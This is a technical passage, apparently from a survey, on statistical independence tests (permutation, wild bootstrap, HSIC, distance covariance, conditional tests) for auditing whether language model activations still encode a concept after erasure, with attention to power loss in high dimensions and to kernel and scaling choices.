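The simplest fix is to use one activation per prompt, either from a fixed position, such as the last token, or averaged over all tokens. For their biographies, Simai and colleagues used BERT's activation at a special token that stands for the whole text, and averaged over the tokens for the other models. A negative result then applies only to that position or average. For example, if a concept raised a coordinate at one token and lowered it equally at another, the two effects would cancel in the average.

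To keep every token, a researcher can shuffle labels between whole prompts, so that all tokens in a prompt get the same new label. This is valid if the prompts are exchangeable. If several prompts share an author or template that always has the same label, they must be relabeled as a group. If each template appears with both labels, the researcher should shuffle within templates, which also restores the power that ordinary shuffling loses.

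*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) explains that the usual p-value remains valid under restricted shuffling if the allowed shuffles form a subgroup. This means that applying two allowed shuffles in succession, or undoing one, must give another allowed shuffle. Moving whole prompts and shuffling within templates both meet this condition.

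Some sensible-looking restrictions on which shuffles are allowed can make the p-value invalid. One common scheme allows only shuffles that draw half of each new group from one original group and half from the other. Ramdas and colleagues cite evidence that this can produce far too many false alarms, especially at strict significance levels. In their example with four samples and three allowed rearrangements, the p-value equals 1/3 half the time, but a valid p-value could equal 1/3 at most a third of the time. They correct the formula by drawing one extra rearrangement at random and applying its inverse before each of the others.

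An audit with many tokens may still have little independent data. With six prompts, three for each label, a test that shuffles whole prompts has 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels doesn't change the distance covariance, so these give only ten distinct values, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. The test can never reject at level 0.05, however many tokens each prompt contains. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 926 independent ones for comparing means. Longer prompts could never raise that number above 1,000, but twice as many prompts would double it.

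### Long sequences

Some data offer no independent units to shuffle, such as the activations along one long document or conversation. Diz-Castro and colleagues studied sequences in which nearby samples depend on each other but distant ones hardly do. They calibrate HSIC with a *wild bootstrap*, which multiplies the data by random weights instead of reordering them:

1. Compute the double-centred similarity matrices for X and C.
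2. Draw a random weight for each position in the sequence. The weights have mean 0 and variance 1, and nearby positions receive similar weights. Diz-Castro and colleagues make each weight a moving average of ℓ independent normal variables.
3. Subtract the average weight. Then multiply each matching pair of entries by the weights of its two positions, and average over all n² entries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for instance 1,000 times, and reject independence if the true statistic is at or above the 95th percentile of the results.

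HSIC is based on average products of features of X and features of C. If X and C are independent, these averages approach zero as the sample grows, but more slowly when neighbouring products are similar. Weights that change slowly along the sequence preserve this similarity, so the simulated averages fluctuate about as much as the real ones. With ℓ = 1 the weights are independent, and the method has the same flaw as shuffling single tokens.

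To measure how much this matters, Diz-Castro and colleagues used pairs of random curves that evolved over time independently of each other. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which HSIC with Gaussian kernels falsely rejected independence at level 0.05.

| Dependence along the sequence | Samples | Independent weights (ℓ = 1) | Short window (ℓ = 5 or 8) | Long window (ℓ = 25 or 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
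| None | 100 | 4.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| None | 1,000 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Strong | 100 | 76.9% | 32.4% | 9.6% |
| Strong | 1,000 | 91.9% | 24.4% | 5.8% |

Collecting more data raised the naive test's false alarm rate from 77% to 92%. A long window largely fixed this, but it made the test too conservative when the samples were independent, which reduces its power. Diz-Castro and colleagues describe choosing the window from the data as an open problem.

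The wild bootstrap also has weaker guarantees than a permutation test. Its level is correct only in the limit of long sequences, and it assumes that the distribution stays the same along the sequence, which may not hold for activations near the start of a prompt. When there are many separate prompts, shuffling whole prompts is safer.

Other methods for sequences shift the labels along the text by a random amount or shuffle them in blocks. Diz-Castro and colleagues point out that these methods require the whole sequence of activations to be independent of the whole sequence of labels. A rejection might then mean only that the activation at one token depends on the label of an earlier token.

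An auditor can test whether the collected samples are related. Li, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, compute HSIC between each observation and the one m steps earlier, and add up the results for several values of m. Running this test on activations in the order they were collected could reveal dependence between neighbouring samples. It would probably miss dependence between texts by the same author if they are scattered through the dataset. As with any test, a non-rejection could mean that there is no dependence or that the test failed to detect it. Records of where each text came from are better evidence of whether the samples are related.

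### Fitting and testing on the same data

An eraser uses the labels to change the activations, so testing it on the data it was fitted to makes the activations look more independent of the concept than they are. After linear erasure, for example, HSIC with linear kernels is exactly zero on the eraser's own data. No shuffled value can be smaller, so the p-value is 1, however much dependence remains in new data. An eraser trained with an HSIC penalty, like the one by Simai and colleagues, has a subtler version of this problem because it minimises the test statistic on the training data.

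Testing whether a linear probe's scores depend on the labels of the samples it was trained on can produce a false positive. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 samples, the probe can usually fit any assignment of labels perfectly, so the test will reject independence even when the labels are random.

Refitting a probe after every shuffle gives a valid p-value, because the fitting becomes part of the statistic. If an eraser is refitted this way, the shuffled data show what would happen if the *original* activations were independent of the concept. But the auditor wants to know whether the output of one particular eraser is independent of the concept, and testing that requires data that weren't used to fit the eraser.

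Simai and colleagues tested their eraser on held-out data, split into 20 disjoint subsamples for each sample size. If the subsamples are independent of one another and of the fitting data, and the erased activations are independent of the concept, a test at level 0.05 should reject on average one subsample in 20. The probability of four or more rejections would be about 1.6%.

The split must keep each group in the data, such as the texts by one author, on one side. Otherwise, the test data are not independent of the data used to fit the eraser. Preprocessing that ignores the labels, such as standardising the coordinates or setting the bandwidth from the median distance, gives the same result for every shuffle, so the permutation test is valid without a split for that step.

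Held-out data lose their value when a developer keeps adjusting an eraser and retesting it until the test no longer rejects independence. Suppose each version leaves a dependence that the test detects 80% of the time. Even with fresh data for each test, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An audit should therefore report how many versions the developer tested.

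### Testing many layers and positions

If an auditor tests 32 layers at level 0.05 and the results are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction is valid for any relationship between the tests, but it is wasteful when they overlap. A better method uses the largest statistic across layers:

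1. Apply the same shuffle of the labels at every layer, so that the shuffled data keep the relationships between layers.
2. Put the layers on a common scale. For each layer, subtract the mean of its M + 1 values and divide by their standard deviation.
3. For the true labels and for each shuffle, record the largest value across layers.
4. Rank the maximum for the true labels among all M + 1 maxima to obtain the p-value.

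The earlier proof applies unchanged because the maximum is itself a statistic. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) proves validity for both sums and maxima in this way. If the statistics from 32 layers are almost perfectly correlated, the maximum needs hardly any correction for multiple testing.

Correcting for multiple tests protects against false positives, but an auditor who wants to show that a concept is absent has more reason to worry about false negatives. If a normally distributed statistic has 80% power at level 0.05, its power falls to about 36% at the Bonferroni level for 32 tests. Adding irrelevant layers and positions therefore makes it easier to find no significant dependence. An auditor can limit this by choosing a few layers and positions in advance and reporting uncorrected p-values alongside corrected ones. The auditor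 can also use half of the data to select the layer with the strongest evidence of dependence, then test only that layer on the other half.

### When topic or wording links the activations to the concept

A valid test may reject independence for a reason that does not interest the auditor. Simai and colleagues divided a set of prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Activations that encoded only the topic would therefore depend on toxicity. To make them independent of toxicity, an eraser would have to damage the information about topic.

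The auditor may instead want to know whether the activations contain information about the concept beyond what the topic reveals. This is a test of *conditional independence*. X and C are conditionally independent given a third variable Z, such as topic, if they are independent among inputs with the same value of Z. Neither kind of independence implies the other. Activations that encode only topic may depend on C overall but not within a topic. X and C can also be dependent within each half of a dataset but independent over the whole, because the two dependences cancel out.

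When Z has a few categories, the auditor can shuffle labels within each category. In the biography dataset, this means shuffling gender labels within each of the 28 professions. This test is as exact as the ordinary permutation test, and it requires the labels to be exchangeable only within each profession. A natural statistic is the sum of the distance covariances within each profession. Professions in which everyone has the same gender add zero to this sum.

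Coarse categories only partly solve the problem. A topic labelled "politics" may contain calm policy questions and angry arguments about elections. If the angry arguments are more often toxic, activations that encode the finer topic will still depend on toxicity within the category. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer inputs to shuffle in each. If Z is a continuous description of the text, every input may have a different value, which leaves no inputs to shuffle with each other.

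### Why conditional tests need assumptions

Shah and Peters (2020) proved that finer measurement cannot solve this problem in general. If Z is continuous, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every conditionally independent distribution has power of at most α against every alternative, so it does no better than rejecting at random. Banerjee (2025), in *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs*, notes that later work established similar results and that any useful test must therefore assume some structure in the data.

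Suppose, for example, that Z is a topic score whose tenth decimal place encodes C. Then Z determines C, so X and C are conditionally independent given Z. In a realistic sample, nobody could discover the code, and the data would look just like data in which X and C depend on each other among inputs with nearly the same topic score. A test that must avoid false alarms for every such code can hardly ever reject. Unconditional permutation tests do not have this problem. They control false alarms whenever the variables are independent and still detect many kinds of dependence, although no test has power against every kind at once.

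Comparing inputs with similar values of Z, which are usually assumed to behave similarly, works poorly when Z has many coordinates. Banerjee points out that with n inputs and d coordinates, typical distances between neighbours shrink no faster than n^(−1/d). With 10,000 inputs, this factor is 0.0001 for one coordinate but 0.63 for 20. Nearest neighbours in a 20-dimensional description of a text may therefore still differ considerably in topic.

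Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, faced this difficulty when Z was an entire speech. They asked whether summaries written by two language models revealed more about the faction and gender of speakers in the German parliament than the speech itself did. They converted the speeches and summaries into numerical representations, called embeddings, and applied an existing test for differences in conditional means. For every combination of embeddings they tried, the test detected additional information in the summaries.

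Such a rejection could mean either that the summary contains information the speech lacks, or that the embedding of the speech lost information the summary kept. Simnacher and colleagues prove that a valid test of the embeddings is also valid for the texts if the speech embedding retains what the speech reveals about either the speaker attribute or the summary's embedding. In partly simulated data, tests with adequate embeddings had the correct false-alarm rate for categorical attributes. With inadequate embeddings, the excess of false alarms ranged from negligible to steeply increasing with sample size. The agreement between embeddings supports their finding about the summaries, but all the embeddings could have lost the same information.

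If the test conditions on the complete prompt, activations can add information about C only if the model learned something relevant in training, because it computes them from that prompt. Simnacher and colleagues make this argument for summaries and suggest memorised speeches as the likely source of extra information. In their illustration with nearest-neighbour models, the test rejected about 5% of the time when the test data were absent from the training data. It rejected more often when they were included, especially for models that averaged over fewer neighbours and so memorised more.

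An auditor who conditions on the whole prompt is therefore testing for memorisation. Activations could encode an author's gender perfectly and still pass the test if the prompt reveals it. To test whether the activations encode the concept beyond topic, the auditor must condition on topic but not on the wording that expresses the concept.

The impossibility result does not apply when the distribution of one variable given Z is known. Banerjee describes the *conditional randomisation test*, which repeatedly draws new values of X from its known distribution given Z, recomputes the statistic for each draw, and ranks the original statistic among the results. Nobody knows this distribution for activations with thousands of coordinates. But conditional independence is symmetric, so a researcher can redraw the labels instead, which requires only the probability of each label given Z. A classifier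 can estimate that probability, but a poor estimate can cause false alarms. If the researcher writes the prompts and assigns the concept at random within each topic, the probability is known exactly and the test is valid. The result then applies to prompts constructed this way and may not hold for natural text.

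## Which dependence the tests miss when activations have many dimensions

A permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% however many coordinates the activations have, but its power can fall towards 5%. With thousands of coordinates, many kinds of dependence raise the population values of distance covariance and HSIC so little above zero that the test can't distinguish the increase from chance at any realistic sample size.

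### How distances lose nonlinear information

Zhu and colleagues explain the loss by expanding the Euclidean distance around its typical value. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and tr(Σ) its trace, which is the sum of the coordinates' variances. The average squared distance between two activations is τ² = E|X − X′|² = 2tr(Σ). Write L for the relative deviation of a squared distance from this average:

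L = (|X − X′|² − τ²)/τ²

For small L, √(1 + L) is close to 1 + L/2, so

|X − X′| ≈ τ(1 + L/2) = τ/2 + |X − X′|²/(2τ)

The relative error is of order L². A squared distance is a sum of p contributions, one per coordinate. If the coordinates depend only weakly on one another, the deviations in these contributions largely cancel, and L shrinks as 1/√p. For 4,096 independent normal coordinates with equal variance, L is typically about 0.022, so the distances themselves vary by about 1.1%.

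The next step is double-centring, which removes constants and any term that depends on only one of the two activations. Since |X − X′|² = |X|² + |X′|² − 2⟨X, X′⟩, only the inner product survives. With μ as the mean activation, the double-centred distance is approximately

−⟨X − μ, X′ − μ⟩/τ

Apart from the factor −1/τ, this is the centred linear kernel. Now let the second variable be a vector Y that also has many coordinates, so that the same approximation holds for its distances. Distance covariance is the average product of the two double-centred distances. Because the two draws are independent, this average splits into squared covariances:

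dCov²(X, Y) ≈ (1/(τ_X τ_Y)) × the sum over all i and j of cov(X_i, Y_j)²

The right-hand side is HSIC with linear kernels, up to a constant, so it misses any dependence that leaves every coordinate of X uncorrelated with every coordinate of Y. Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the sample statistic, both when the sample size is fixed and when it grows much more slowly than the dimensions.

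HSIC has the same problem with a Gaussian kernel or a Laplacian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/γ), where γ is the bandwidth. Researchers usually set the bandwidth to the median distance, which is close to τ. Nearly all the distances then fall within a range so narrow that the kernel is almost linear across it. HSIC therefore has the same leading term as distance covariance, multiplied by a different constant.

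Nonlinear dependence still affects the statistic through the terms that the approximation drops, and the test's power to detect it depends on how large those terms are relative to random variation.

### How quickly power falls in simulations

Zhu and colleagues simulated pairs of vectors in which X determines Y completely. The coordinates of X were standard normal, and each coordinate of Y was either the square of the matching coordinate of X or the logarithm of its absolute value. Both functions are symmetric around zero, so all the covariances between X and Y are zero. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 simulated datasets in which each test rejected independence at level 0.05, with 60 samples per dataset. The marginal test adds up the distance covariances of all pairs of single coordinates.

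| Relationship | Coordinates of X | p | Distance covariance | HSIC, Gaussian | HSIC, Laplacian | Marginal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x² | Independent | 5 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| y = x² | Independent | 30 | 34.6% | 36.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| y = log\|x\| | Independent | 5 | 80.2% | 80.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| y = log\|x\| | Independent | 30 | 12.2% | 11.9% | 21.7% | 100% |
| y = x² | Correlated | 30 | 82.4% | 91.8% | 100% | 100% |

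Thirty coordinates were enough to reduce the power of distance covariance from 99% to 35%, and a language model's activations have thousands. Each added coordinate of Y was also an exact function of X, so the dependence did not become weaker in any ordinary sense.

The marginal test kept its power because it computes only one-dimensional distances. It is somewhat weaker than the joint tests when the dependence is linear, and it cannot detect dependence that appears only when several coordinates are taken together. Correlation between coordinates also preserved much of the power, which matters for real activations.

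### What remains visible when the concept has two values

In the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, the dimensions of both variables grow, whereas a concept such as gender is usually a single number with two values. The expansion still applies to the activations. For labels 0 and 1, |C − C′| equals its own square, so the label distances need no approximation. With π as the probability that C = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ as the mean activations of the two groups, the leading term is

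dCov²(X, C) ≈ 2π²(1 − π)² |μ₁ − μ₀|²/τ

Under this approximation, the test detects only a difference in means, as a linear probe does. But the approximation requires all distances to be close to one typical value, and they aren't if the groups differ substantially in total variance. Two activations from group 1 are then about √(2tr(Σ₁)) apart, and two from group 0 are about √(2tr(Σ₀)) apart. If the means are equal, activations from different groups are about √(tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₀)) apart. Because the square root is concave, twice the distance between groups exceeds the sum of the two distances within groups, so the energy distance is positive even though the means are equal.

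Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, work out what this means for permutation tests. They consider energy distance and MMD with Gaussian or Laplacian kernels, for groups of n₁ and n₀ samples whose coordinates are only weakly dependent:

- **Power approaches 100%** if the average squared mean difference per coordinate, or the average variance difference per coordinate, does not vanish as p grows.
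- **Power falls to the level or below** if the sample grows much more slowly than p, and both the total squared mean difference and the difference in total variance are much smaller than √(p/(n₁n₀)).
- **With a fixed sample size**, some power can remain under those conditions. It also falls to the level if the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices add up to much less than p.

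A difference in variances affects the tests only through its sum across coordinates. If the concept raises the variance of half the coordinates and lowers that of the others by the same amount, the changes cancel.

One of their simulations resembles the running example. Each sample had up to several hundred coordinates with values 0 or 1. In one group, all the coordinates were independent coin tosses. In the other, some of them came in triples, with the third coordinate indicating whether the first two were equal. Any two coordinates then have the same joint distribution in both groups, although two members of a triple determine the third. With 70 samples in one group and 30 in the other, none of the distance and kernel tests had useful power, as the theory predicted.

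The same tests can work very well on other high-dimensional data. When Zhu and Shao compared 235-measurement spectra of strawberry purées with those of other purées, every test had very high power even with small samples. High dimensionality reduces power mainly when the groups have similar means and similar total variance. Linear erasure deliberately makes the means equal, so an auditor testing erased activations starts with the first of these conditions already met.

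### The running example with thousands of coordinates

In the running example, where C is the sign of X₁X₂, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 within each group. The groups differ in the covariance of the first two coordinates. When C = +1, the product X₁X₂ is always positive and its mean is E|X₁| × E|X₂| = 2/π. When C = −1, the mean is −2/π. The two covariance matrices therefore differ by 4/π in two symmetric entries and agree everywhere else. The sum of squared differences is

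2 × (4/π)² ≈ 3.24

This number stays the same no matter how many noise coordinates there are, so it becomes negligible compared with p. The example therefore meets Zhu and Shao's conditions for trivial power, even though X determines C exactly.

That result concerns a limit. Continuing the expansion by one term gives an estimate for a particular p. If the groups have similar means and covariance matrices, and T is their average total variance, the energy distance between them is approximately

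D ≈ |μ₁ − μ₀|²/(2T)^(1/2) + (tr(Σ₁) − tr(Σ₀))²/(4(2T)^(3/2)) + ‖Σ₁ − Σ₀‖²/(2(2T)^(3/2))

where ‖Σ₁ − Σ₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Only the last term is present in the running example. With T = p, it gives D ≈ 0.57/p^1.5.

*Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2019) proves that when X and C are independent and p is large, the corrected estimate of dCor² multiplied by √(n(n − 1)/2) is approximately standard normal. For two groups of equal size and coordinates with variance 1, the corrected estimate of dCov² then has a standard deviation of about 1/(2n). The population value is D/8, which is about nD/4 standard deviations above zero. A test at level 0.05 reaches 80% power when nD/4 is about 2.5.

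The next table applies this calculation to 4,096 normal coordinates. The sample sizes are approximate totals for both groups together.

| Difference between the groups | Samples for 80% power | How the number changes with p |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by one standard deviation in one coordinate | 900 | Grows as √p |
| Variance 5% higher in every coordinate | 700 | Falls as 1/√p |
| Variance 5% higher in half the coordinates, 5% lower in the rest | 1.4 million | Grows as √p |
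| C is the sign of X₁X₂ | 4.5 million | Grows as p^1.5 |
| C is the sign of X₁X₂X₃ | 20 billion | Grows as p^2.5 |

The last row uses one more term of the expansion because the groups in that row have equal means and equal covariance matrices. More generally, if the groups first differ in the average product of k coordinates, the required sample size grows as p^(k − 1/2).

With 10,000 samples, the test would almost always detect the dependence in the running example at p = 30, but only about 40% of the time at p = 100. At p = 4,096 its power would be about 5.1%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, so failing to reject would be almost no evidence of independence. The marginal test would not help, because it examines one coordinate at a time.

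The first two rows matter just as much for an auditor. Many audits could collect enough samples to detect a concept that shifts the mean by one standard deviation in a single coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and have similar variances, a non-rejection with several thousand samples is therefore evidence against a linear trace of this size and against a general change in variance.

### Comparing dimensions fairly

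Whether power falls with dimension depends on how the dependence changes as coordinates are added. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show how the design of simulations has misled researchers about this. Suppose a test compares two normal distributions with the same variances, one of them centred at the origin. The other could be centred at (1, 0, …, 0) or at (1, 1, …, 1). In the second design, every new coordinate adds evidence of a difference, so the problem becomes easier as the number of coordinates grows. Some researchers used the second design in published simulations and found that power hardly changed with dimension, while others used the first and found that it fell quickly. Neither group justified its choice.

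Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the amount of information constant. For two groups, this means a constant Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily an ideal observer could tell the two distributions apart. For independence tests, it means constant mutual information. By this standard, (1, 0, …, 0) is the fair design. They found that the power of kernel and distance tests falls with dimension in every fair comparison they tried. The running example is also fair, because X contains exactly one bit of information about C for every p.

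The population value of MMD² shrinks as the number of dimensions, p, grows. With a Gaussian kernel and a fixed difference in means between normal distributions, it falls no more slowly than 1/p, and it falls at that rate when the bandwidth is near the median distance. With that bandwidth, it falls as 1/p² for a fixed difference in the variance of one coordinate. In another simulation, two normal vectors had a constant number of correlated coordinate pairs. Distance correlation lost power as noise coordinates were added, although the dependence was entirely linear.

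These results contradict a claim that Reddi and colleagues quote from a presentation by Székely, that the test has very good power "especially for high dimensions". Reddi and colleagues suggest that people confuse estimation with testing. The error in estimating MMD does not grow with the dimension, but if the true value shrinks while the error stays the same, the test becomes worse at distinguishing that value from zero. In their simulations, distance correlation lost power in the same way with and without the bias correction.

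Even if a language model spreads a concept over many coordinates, as in the design with (1, 1, …, 1), the spreading alone does not affect a test based on Euclidean distances when the noise has the same variance in every direction. A shift of 1/√p in each of the p coordinates has the same length as a shift of 1 in one coordinate, and a rotation turns one into the other without changing any distance. Power improves only if the whole shift becomes longer relative to the noise. A wider model might represent the concept more strongly and so produce a longer shift, but an auditor who has one particular model cannot rely on that. For that auditor, the fair comparison measures how much power the test loses because of coordinates unrelated to the concept.

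### Between the two kinds of theorem

With enough samples, the tests can detect nonlinear dependence in many dimensions. Gao and colleagues prove this for vectors X and Y with p coordinates each, when the number of samples n grows faster than p². They assume that X has a symmetric distribution, that coordinates far enough apart in the list are independent, and that each coordinate of Y is an even function of the matching coordinate of X. The simulated relationship y = x² fits these assumptions, but a two-valued concept that depends on one or two coordinates does not.

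Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, find that tests comparing two groups directly with MMD or energy distance can detect differences in means, variances, covariances and higher-order features when the dimension p is only moderately high relative to the sample size n. Their results are compatible with those of Zhu and Shao, which apply to a different relationship between n and p.

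Neither theorem covers a typical audit. If X and Y each have 4,096 independent coordinates, the theorem that nonlinear dependence becomes invisible applies only when n is far below √p, which is 64. The theorem that it becomes visible applies only when n is far above p², which is about 17 million. Most audits have between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand samples. An auditor therefore cannot cite either theorem for or against the test and has to estimate its power for the sample size and kind of dependence at hand.

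Gao and colleagues prove that the second condition is sufficient for their alternatives, but not that it is necessary. Huang and Song (2026), in *Paired Sample Tests for High-dimensional Uncorrelatedness via Random Integration*, overstate this result when they write that distance correlation keeps its ability to detect nonlinear dependence only if p²/n approaches zero. Gao and colleagues show that dCor² is at least of order 1/p in these cases, while its estimate varies randomly by order 1/n under independence. This suggests that a sample growing somewhat faster than p might be enough.

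The condition may be too weak for other kinds of dependence. When C is the sign of X₁X₂X₃, the calculation above requires n to grow as p^2.5. If n grew as p^2.25, the condition would be satisfied, but the power would still fall to the false-alarm rate.

Because independence tests usually become tests of correlation when p is much larger than n, Huang and Song propose testing for correlation directly. An auditor who does so loses little power in that setting and is less likely to overstate what a non-rejection means.

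P-values from the normal approximation become more accurate as the dimension p grows, but this does not affect false negatives. Gao and colleagues call the improvement a blessing of dimensionality. In their simulations with 100 samples, the largest gap between the estimated density of their statistic under independence and the normal density fell from 0.096 at p = 10 to 0.018 at p = 500.

### Correlated coordinates and effective dimension

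The calculations so far assumed independent coordinates with equal variances, and activations have neither property. What makes distances nearly equal is not the number of coordinates itself but the averaging over many separate sources of variation. Zhu and colleagues give a general formula for the variance of L. If the activations follow a normal distribution, it simplifies to

E[L²] = 2tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)²

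The *effective dimension* is the inverse of the ratio on the right without the factor 2:

d = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²)

d equals p when all coordinates are independent and have the same variance, and 1 when one direction contains all the variance. The relative standard deviation of a distance is approximately 1/√(2d), which is about 1% for d = 4,096 and 10% for d = 50.

This helps explain the last row of the simulation table. In that row, the correlation between coordinates i and j of X was 0.7^|i − j|, which gives the 30 coordinates an effective dimension of about 11. Distance covariance had 82% power, between the 99% for five independent coordinates and the 35% for thirty.

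Zhu and colleagues' theorem allows some correlation among the coordinates. In one of their examples, a few common factors influence all the coordinates, but the factors' share of the total variance must shrink as 1/√p. If a few directions contain a fixed share of the variance, L does not become small and the theorem no longer applies. The tests can then still detect nonlinear dependence even when p is in the thousands.

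How much a low effective dimension helps depends on how much of the variance lies in the components that determine the concept. Suppose the activations have an effective dimension d of 50 and, as in the running example, the sign of the product of two independent normal components determines C. If each component contains a share s of the total variance, the required sample is about 17/(s²√d) by the earlier approximation. With 5% of the variance in each component, 80% power requires about 1,000 samples. With only 1/4,096 in each, it requires about 41 million, roughly nine times as many as with 4,096 equal coordinates.

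The test has thus gained power in the high-variance directions and lost it in the others. A protected or monitored concept may not lie in those high-variance directions. An auditor should therefore consider both the effective dimension and where the concept could remain, especially after erasure, which may have removed the concept from the most obvious directions and left it elsewhere.

When there are fewer samples than coordinates, the effective dimension computed from the sample covariance matrix is too low. For 4,096 independent coordinates and 500 samples, the estimate would be about 445. This error makes the test look better suited to the data than it is.

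The spread of the distances can also be a misleading guide to the effective dimension. The general formula by Zhu and colleagues includes the covariances between squared coordinates, which are large when some activations are much longer than others. Even with 4,096 equally important directions, if the lengths varied by 20%, the distances would vary about as much as if the effective dimension were 25. The tests could then detect a concept that affects the length of the activations, but they would be no better at detecting one that affects only their direction. A more reliable estimate of tr(Σ²) is the average squared inner product between pairs of different activations, after subtracting a mean computed from other data.

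### What one outlier coordinate does to the distances

In many language models, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest, and a single one of these outliers can dominate the Euclidean distance. Suppose that 4,095 independent coordinates have standard deviation 1 and the last one has a larger standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of the outlier | Its share of the average squared distance | Effective dimension |
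|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 4,096 |
| 30 | 18% | 31 |
| 100 | 71% | 2 |

In the last row, the distance between two activations mostly reflects how much they differ in one outlier coordinate. If the concept affects that coordinate, distance covariance will detect the dependence easily, even when it is nonlinear. Otherwise, variation in that coordinate is noise that hides changes in the others.

An outlier coordinate can greatly increase the sample these tests need, even for dependence that a linear probe could find. For a fixed difference in means, the required sample size is proportional to √tr(Σ²). One coordinate with standard deviation 30 raises √tr(Σ²) from 64 to about 900. This increases the sample needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation in an ordinary coordinate from about 900 to roughly 13,000. The tests can therefore miss a simple linear dependence that they might detect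 if the outlier coordinate were rescaled.

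## Choosing scaling, kernels and learned features to raise power

Before running a test, an auditor decides how to scale the activations, whether to drop some dimensions, which kernel to use, and whether to train features for the test. These choices do not affect the false-alarm rate of a permutation test if the auditor makes them without using the test samples' labels, but they can change the number of samples required by a factor of more than 100. The sample sizes below are approximate totals across two groups of equal size, at 80% power and level 0.05. Unless stated otherwise, they assume 4,096 independent normal coordinates with equal variance.

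### Standardising and whitening

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so no single coordinate dominates the distances. If one outlier coordinate has standard deviation 30, standardising cuts the sample needed to detect a one-standard-deviation shift in an ordinary coordinate from 13,000 back to about 900. But standardising reduces power when the concept shifts the outlier coordinate itself. The test then needs about 900 samples to detect the shift, compared with a few dozen on the raw activations.

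The auditor should standardise each coordinate using the mean and standard deviation computed from both groups together. Standardising each group separately would give the groups equal means and variances in every coordinate, removing differences the test should find.

Whitening rotates and rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1. This makes a concept in a low-variance direction easier to detect and a concept in a high-variance direction harder. In the earlier example with an effective dimension of 50, the sign of the product of two components determines the concept. Whitening changes the required sample size to 4.5 million, up from about 1,000 if each component contains 5% of the variance and down from 41 million if each contains 1/4,096.

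Whitening can also leave the test with no power. When there are no more samples than coordinates, whitening the samples with their own covariance matrix generally makes every pair equally far apart. Every shuffle then gives the same statistic, and the p-value is 1 even if the activations determine the concept. An auditor can avoid this by estimating the covariance matrix from a much larger set of other activations, which need no labels.

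### Reducing the number of dimensions

Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. In the running example, where C is the sign of X₁X₂, reducing the activations to 50 dimensions of equal variance cuts the required sample size from 4.5 million to about 6,000, provided the reduction keeps both X₁ and X₂.

Reducing the dimensions helps only if it keeps the right directions. If the reduction keeps X₁ but drops X₂, the remaining activations are independent of the concept, so no test can detect the concept in them. A non-rejection therefore applies only to the dimensions the auditor kept, which is a serious limitation after erasure.

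Random projections save computing time but do not generally raise power. They discard part of every signal, although they do not favour high-variance directions. Projecting 4,096 equal coordinates onto 50 random directions keeps about 1.2% of the squared length of a mean shift. The sample needed to detect a one-standard-deviation shift in one coordinate rises from 900 to about 8,000.

### Setting the bandwidth

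The usual kernel bandwidth is the median distance between samples. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2024) calls this a reasonable first guess for many types of data, but *Adaptive Test of Independence Based on HSIC Measures* (Albert, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) points out that it has no theoretical guarantee.

For activations with thousands of coordinates, the median is a poor choice if the auditor is looking for nonlinear dependence. Apart from factors that depend on the length of each activation, the Gaussian kernel equals

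exp(u) = 1 + u + u²/2 + …, where u = ⟨x, x′⟩/σ²

The term u detects differences in means, and u² detects differences in the average products of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, inner products are typically about 64 in size. Setting σ to the median distance gives σ² ≈ 8,192, so u is about 0.008 and the squared term is negligible. With σ at one eighth of the median distance, σ² is 128 and u is about 0.5, so the squared term matters.

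| Bandwidth | Samples to detect a one-standard-deviation shift in one coordinate | Samples to detect the sign of X₁X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 900 | 4.5 million |
| 1/2 of the median | 900 | 1.1 million |
| 1/4 of the median | 900 | 290,000 |
| 1/8 of the median | 1,100 | 87,000 |
| 1/16 of the median | 17,000 | 330,000 |

Reducing the bandwidth to an eighth of the median cuts the sample size needed for the running example by a factor of about 50 and makes the linear shift only slightly harder to detect. At a sixteenth of the median, a few unusually close pairs dominate the statistic, and the test loses power for both the running example and the linear shift.

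On the running example, HSIC needs even fewer samples, about 25,000, with a kernel that contains only the squared term, ⟨x, x′⟩². If we first subtract the overall mean from the activations, this kernel's features are the products of pairs of coordinates. But the kernel is not characteristic, and it misses both the sign of X₁X₂X₃ and a pure shift in means between groups of equal size.

### Combining several bandwidths

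The best bandwidth depends on the form of the dependence, which the auditor does not know. Trying several and reporting the smallest p-value would cause too many false alarms. Albert and colleagues combine the tests and correct their levels:

1. Choose a list of bandwidths and give each a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1.
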